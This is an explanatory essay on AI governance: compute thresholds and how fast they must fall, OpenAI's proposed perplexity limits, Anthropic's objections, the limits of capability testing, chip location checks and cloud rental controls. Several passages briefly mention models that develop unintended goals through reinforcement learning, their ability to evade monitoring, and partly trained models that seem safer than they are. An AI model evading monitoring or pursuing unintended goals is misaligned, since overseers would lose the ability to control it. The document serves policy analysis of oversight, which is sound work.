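A compute cap changes who is likely to discover new dangers first. Large developers that obey the cap have to stop at the same number of FLOP as everyone else, so their larger budgets no longer let them discover those dangers before others. A covert project that exceeds the cap would probably discover them first and would have no reason to report them. The cap may still delay the dangers by years, but governments would have less chance to study them in advance.

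### Lowering the threshold

To keep covering the same ability, a threshold has to fall as fast as the compute that the ability requires. Over five years, it would have to fall 243-fold if the required compute drops by a factor of 3 each year, and 100,000-fold if it drops by a factor of 10.

| Threshold today (FLOP) | After five years at 3× a year | After five years at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California, Illinois) | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 |
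| 10^25 (European Union) | 4.1 × 10^22 | 10^20 |
| 10^24 (draft treaty's cap) | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^19 |

A reporting law with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, roughly the computation used to train GPT-2, could apply to a student project. Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s can do that much computation in less than 18 hours. At $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $850. If chips' price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the same run would cost about $115 in five years.

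Nearly all the models the threshold covered would be harmless, because it would have to be set for the most efficient methods anyone had, while most developers would use less efficient ones or train models for narrow purposes. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the burden is more manageable, since a training run of 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP would still cost almost $50,000 in five years.

Lowering a cap also makes inspection harder, because inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could exceed a cap of 10^19 FLOP in under 11 minutes. The limit on cluster size would have to fall too, far enough to cover a single gaming card.

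Officials also have to act often. Just before each revision, the threshold is too high by a factor of a^T, where T is the number of years since the previous revision. If a is 10× a year, a threshold that officials revise every two years becomes 100 times too high. To keep the error below a factor of three, they would have to revise it about every six months.

Legislators could avoid the delay by writing a law that lowers the threshold automatically on a schedule, but they would have to guess how fast it should fall. If they assumed 3× a year and the true rate was 10×, the threshold would be about 400 times too high after five years. An automatic schedule is still better than a fixed threshold, provided officials can correct it when new measurements arrive.

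### Raising it instead

Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Regulators may learn that the models just above it are fairly safe, or society may get better at withstanding attacks. As training gets cheaper, more small firms cross a fixed threshold, and supervising them all becomes expensive. JD Supra's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 assumes that the threshold doesn't change.

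A threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps regulators focused on the few companies most likely to encounter new dangers, but older dangers drop out of scope. Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and rises fourfold each year, about as fast as the compute in the largest training runs has grown. After five years it reaches about 10^29 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would then take only 10^21. A developer could reproduce it with a hundred-millionth of the compute that triggers the rule.

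Raising the threshold is reasonable if defences against the older abilities are already in place. A model that can help somebody make a weapon nobody can defend against stays just as dangerous after better models appear. A single moving threshold can't track both the frontier and the spread of older abilities. A law could use two thresholds, with strict duties for the largest training runs and a simple notification for much smaller ones, but the lower threshold would still have to fall every year.

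### Who can change the numbers

The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold through a delegated act, a legal instrument that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. In late 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Act therefore treats compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

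In the United States, the 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to update the figure regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had changed it. California then put the same figure into SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Illinois copied the figure in July 2026.

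Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A tenfold cut would offset one year of progress at 10× a year, or about two years at 3×. The lower threshold would still not cover Kimi K2.5 or the other four leading open-weight models that Epoch AI examined.

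### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Rules based on ability would not need constant correction for better algorithms, if regulators could measure ability well. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that comes from training itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss:

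loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p_i

perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Better predictions lower both numbers.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. OpenAI also published its own scores for the first time. On the logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc.

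Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

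A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute cap when pre-training methods improve. A developer with a better method can get much further under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but under a perplexity limit the same method only gets the developer to the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

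Perplexity's weakness is that it measures only pre-training. thezvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore barely have restrained OpenAI until GPT-5.3. Part of this pattern could be measurement error, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and used only a small amount of test data.

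### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he also argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The following figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores use Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

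| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points at almost the same loss. If Anthropic's version uses the same scale as Epoch AI's, that gap is about a year and a half of frontier progress. Three Claude Sonnet models show a smaller gain of the same kind, from 130 to 140. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3, so a falling limit on loss would have blocked it before the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum.

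His next objection was that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If a model gives zero probability to a single token that occurs in the test text, the logarithm in the formula makes the loss infinite. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. Auditors would notice that trick at once. Subtler tricks, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time instead of one, would be harder to judge.

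Kaplan also worried that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is stronger than the one about manipulation, because a company could follow the rule honestly and still produce a more dangerous model.

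Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would remain under such a limit. He measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their capability scores to perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress remained (95% interval 35% to 75%).

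From this, Ivanov concluded that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else. He is also unsure whether results from open-weight models apply to the leading closed ones. But halving the speed would double the time governments have before AI gains a given ability, so even an incomplete limit could be worthwhile.

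Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reached a similar view. They think the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI. Existing pre-trained models may already be strong enough for further post-training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better models despite the limit. Better pre-training methods that companies couldn't yet use would also add to the overhang, and somebody could leak them. They would therefore restrict research on pre-training algorithms as well.

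Some researchers have explored a different rule, which limits the compute a company may spend on making its models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define that spending so that companies can't avoid the rule by renaming their work. In doubtful cases they would count an activity as capability research, because they think missing something that speeds up AI is the worse mistake. The limit covers reinforcement learning and experiments as well as the final training run. It still weakens as each FLOP of research achieves more, and it needs an auditor who can see how a company uses its chips.

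### Why tests of ability come late

Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposed tracking loss along with a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to what governments worry about, but they are hard to turn into law.

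One reason is that tests become less useful over time. A legal limit written as a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would have loosened greatly overnight in January 2026, when a revision of the index lowered the top score though the models had not changed. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities Kaplan most wants to track were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

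A more basic reason is that a test can't be run until there is a model. Regulators can add up the FLOP of a planned run and refuse permission before it starts. Developers can forecast the loss fairly well from smaller runs, measure it during training, and stop at the limit. But nobody can measure what reinforcement learning has added until some of it has happened. A partly trained model may also seem safer than it is, because later training could draw out abilities that the tests missed.

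By the time a model's abilities can be tested, its weights exist, and somebody could steal them or secretly continue the training. If Barnett is right that governments need to prevent dangerous models rather than manage them afterwards, these tests come too late to be the only safeguard. Heim and Koessler also accept that such tests track risk better than compute does, but reject them as a first filter because the results arrive too late.

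Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a rule that developers wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to leave time for tests. This might stop a company from using a dangerous model too quickly, but the company would already have built it.

All these rules also depend on the developer's cooperation. A covert project won't publish its loss or invite auditors, so inspectors still have to find it through its hardware.

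### Checking where chips are

Chip controls work better when officials know where each chip is. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described a way to check this using the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

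distance ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 30 milliseconds.

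The check fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's key and uses it to respond from another machine, so the chip has to protect the key well. The check also can't distinguish between two buildings in the same city. Its precision is good enough for export controls, which mostly concern what country a chip is in, but verifying a treaty requires knowing whether the chip is in a declared data centre. A state hiding chips within its own borders could pass the check if its hidden site were near the declared one.

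Smugglers could also keep a chip offline. The rule would then have to treat a chip's failure to report as a warning sign, or the chip would have to stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Foreign buyers have reason to dislike a chip that another government could switch off. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

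Location checks make it easier to tighten the rules as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, though they don't slow that fall. If a treaty lowered its limit from sixteen unmonitored H100s to four, inspectors would already know where many of the affected chips were. But most chips already sold may lack a protected key suitable for these checks, Chinese manufacturers might not add one, and roughly a million AI chips already can't be traced to an owner.

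### Renting out chips instead of selling them

Governments could instead keep advanced chips in large data centres and let customers use them over the internet. Chips are hard to recall once sold, but a cloud company can reduce a customer's allowance the same day the rules change. It also knows roughly how much compute each customer has used, because it bills them for it.

Suppose a cloud company has to report any customer who could have trained a model with 10^24 FLOP. That takes about 280,000 hours on an H100, or around $840,000 at $3 an hour. Few customers spend that much, and the company could examine each one that does. If the threshold fell to 10^21 FLOP, 280 hours would be enough, and the company would have to report many ordinary customers.

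A customer could evade the rule by renting from several companies, so those companies would need to share records or report to one authority. Distributed training makes evasion easier, and so does the fact that training is hard to distinguish from heavy use of a finished model. The American rule of November 2026 leaves a gap of this kind for unconnected data centres.

Renting also concentrates power, because a few companies and the governments that regulate them could cut off a university or a whole country. Hospitals and armies may refuse to send their data abroad, and states that fear being cut off have another reason to build their own chip industry. A data centre under joint international control might reassure some of these states, but the rules would be harder to change quickly because several governments would have to agree to each change.
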